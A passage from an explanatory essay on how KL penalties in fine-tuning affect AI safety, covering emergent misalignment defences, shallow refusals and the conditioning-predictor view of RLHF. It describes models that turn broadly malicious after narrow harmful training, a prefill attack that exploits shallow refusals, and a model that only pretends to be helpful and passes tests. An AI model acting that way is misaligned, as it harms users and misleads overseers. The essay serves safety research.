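| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model made the harmful choice in familiar scenarios 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included positive documents. Adding these documents only in the last 1% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The average score on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

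This is good evidence that post-training does not erase what a model learned about AI in pretraining, but it doesn't show that the constraint in DPO was responsible. Tice and colleagues did not vary β, and their post-training data concerned misuse and toxic language rather than the risks covered in the questions. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI also made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one, contrary to what simple inheritance from pretraining would predict. The models were too weak to act as agents, so the study measured which options they selected rather than how they would act.

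### A safe model as the reference

If the reference model already behaves well, keeping the fine-tuned model close to it can be useful. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

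Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added a KL penalty towards the original, safe model to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four domains. The best of the several alternatives they tested was adding 5% ordinary instruction data, chosen because misaligned models assigned it much lower probability than the safe model did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

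| Training domain | General: no defence | General: KL penalty | General: added data | Same domain: no defence | Same domain: KL penalty | Same domain: added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment and kept the answers more coherent than the added data did, but the model also learned less in the training domain. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, since a defence that keeps a model from learning unusual behaviour will do so even when the behaviour is harmless.

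They demonstrated this with algebra problems whose operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but with the KL penalty accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer at all, the penalty did no harm (45% against 42%). The algebra task requires the model to contradict answers it gives with high confidence, whereas Faroese is mostly unfamiliar to it. Both the defence results and these comparisons come from single runs.

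Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the customer's own training data. Applying it to other text instead leaves the model free to learn the new task. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that a KL penalty on other domains produced a model that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that use a small amount of alignment data. Mixing those data into training was not enough to prevent misalignment, while a simple KL penalty on the same data did better than more sophisticated methods. They still found a trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned.

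These results agree with InstructGPT's that a constraint protects behaviour mainly on the kind of text it is applied to, so the choice of text can matter as much as β.

The protection may not last. According to Kaczér and colleagues, earlier work found that misalignment spreads after only a little further training without the penalty. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests this happens because the generally misaligned solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. The penalty keeps the model at the narrow solution, which further training would otherwise move it away from. The penalty also doesn't help against an attacker who has the model's weights, because the attacker can train without it.

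### Safety in the first few tokens

An average KL divergence also doesn't show where in a response the model has changed. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured the divergence between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training at each token, and found most of it in the first few. Making a model without safety training begin its answer with a refusal made it about as safe as a safety-trained one. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models this way. An attacker can exploit this by writing the first words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue.

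A small change to the reference model can produce refusals. Suppose the reference model opens with a refusal in 1% of its responses to a harmful request. A policy that always opens with a refusal has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference model. All of that divergence can come from the opening, because the reference model can already continue a refusal.

However, the KL-regularised objective does not require shallow safety. Suppose harmful answers have a reward of −1, refusals have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. If an answer has begun "Sure, here is how", and the reference model would then break off and refuse 0.1% of the time, the target distribution multiplies the odds of refusal by e¹⁰, so a model that matched it would recover about 96% of the time. But a policy that refuses from the first word almost never samples a compliant opening, so training has little chance to teach the recovery.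 Shallow safety is therefore probably a failure to reach the target distribution in situations that rarely occur during training.

*SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. One would want this pattern from a deeper change that leaves other skills alone, but a large divergence shows only that the model has changed, not that the change makes it safe.

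### A predictor conditioned on feedback

Researchers disagree about what kind of system fine-tuning with a KL penalty produces. On one view, the model still predicts text, and feedback only selects which part of its training distribution it predicts. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis in *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They consider it attractive for safety because a model that predicts what careful people would write might be about as safe as those people. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that searches freely for high rewards.

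Korbak's Bayesian derivation is the main theoretical support, since it shows that the optimum is the pretrained distribution updated on the reward. Hubinger and colleagues also find support in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where early stopping had much the same effect as an explicit penalty and a larger policy gained no more from training than a smaller one. One would expect the second result if most of the ability comes from the prior, though Hubinger and colleagues concede that other hypotheses might predict it too.

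Mode collapse is evidence against the hypothesis, as they acknowledge, because fine-tuned models lose variety that a conditioned predictor should keep. They reply that preference training minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction to pretraining, so some loss of variety is unsurprising. They also suggest that this loss might make models safer, since a pretrained model gives some probability to things that nobody would say. A simpler reply, based on GX-Chen and colleagues' account, is that at a small β the target distribution is itself concentrated on a few answers. But such a target keeps little of the original predictor, which weakens the safety argument as well, and the derivation does not apply at β = 0.

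Cohen and colleagues object that even a perfectly conditioned predictor may contain an imitator's errors about what people would do. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the developer doesn't choose the condition directly. Training for helpfulness might select the condition "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" fits the same feedback. Likewise, a model rewarded for images that people find beautiful might learn to predict a more beautiful world, or one that flatters the rater.

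If the honest character and the pretender would earn the same reward on every training prompt, more feedback of the same kind won't change the odds between them, which the pretraining data set.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the condition clearer, for example by asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. This makes the reward easier to interpret, but it doesn't separate two characters who behave identically in training, whereas changing the prior might. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining text can strongly affect which character a model adopts. Their results don't show that the character is sincere, because a pretender would also choose the harmless option in a test.

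Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that training can select a kind of model nobody intended. The bad medical advice used as training data was consistent both with a model that gives bad medical advice and with one that is malicious in general, and ordinary fine-tuning tended to produce the second. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this. The evidence is less direct for preference training on well-meant examples, because it comes from supervised training on harmful ones. A KL penalty also greatly reduced the effect, but it worked because the reference model was safe. In the 2019 sign-flip accident, the penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop the reward from selecting the worst text the reference model could write.

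### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues report that their feedback came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia. These labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one labeler. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts.

Some evidence suggests that the result was not limited to those individuals. A second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers in it. But the new labelers came from the same vendors, so this is little evidence about people who differ more from the original group.

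A fine-tuned model's toxicity also depends on what the user asks for. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, the largest InstructGPT model produced less toxic text than GPT-3 (0.20 against 0.23 on an automatic scale). When they asked for biased and offensive text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 (0.40 against 0.29), because preference training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

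Where labelers express no preference, the reference model determines the fine-tuned model's behavior, so the people who wrote the pretraining text have an influence that nobody deliberately gave them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of particular groups, so that each group can use a model it endorses. They add that such models might still affect everyone else, and that someone would have to decide which groups to represent and how people could opt out.
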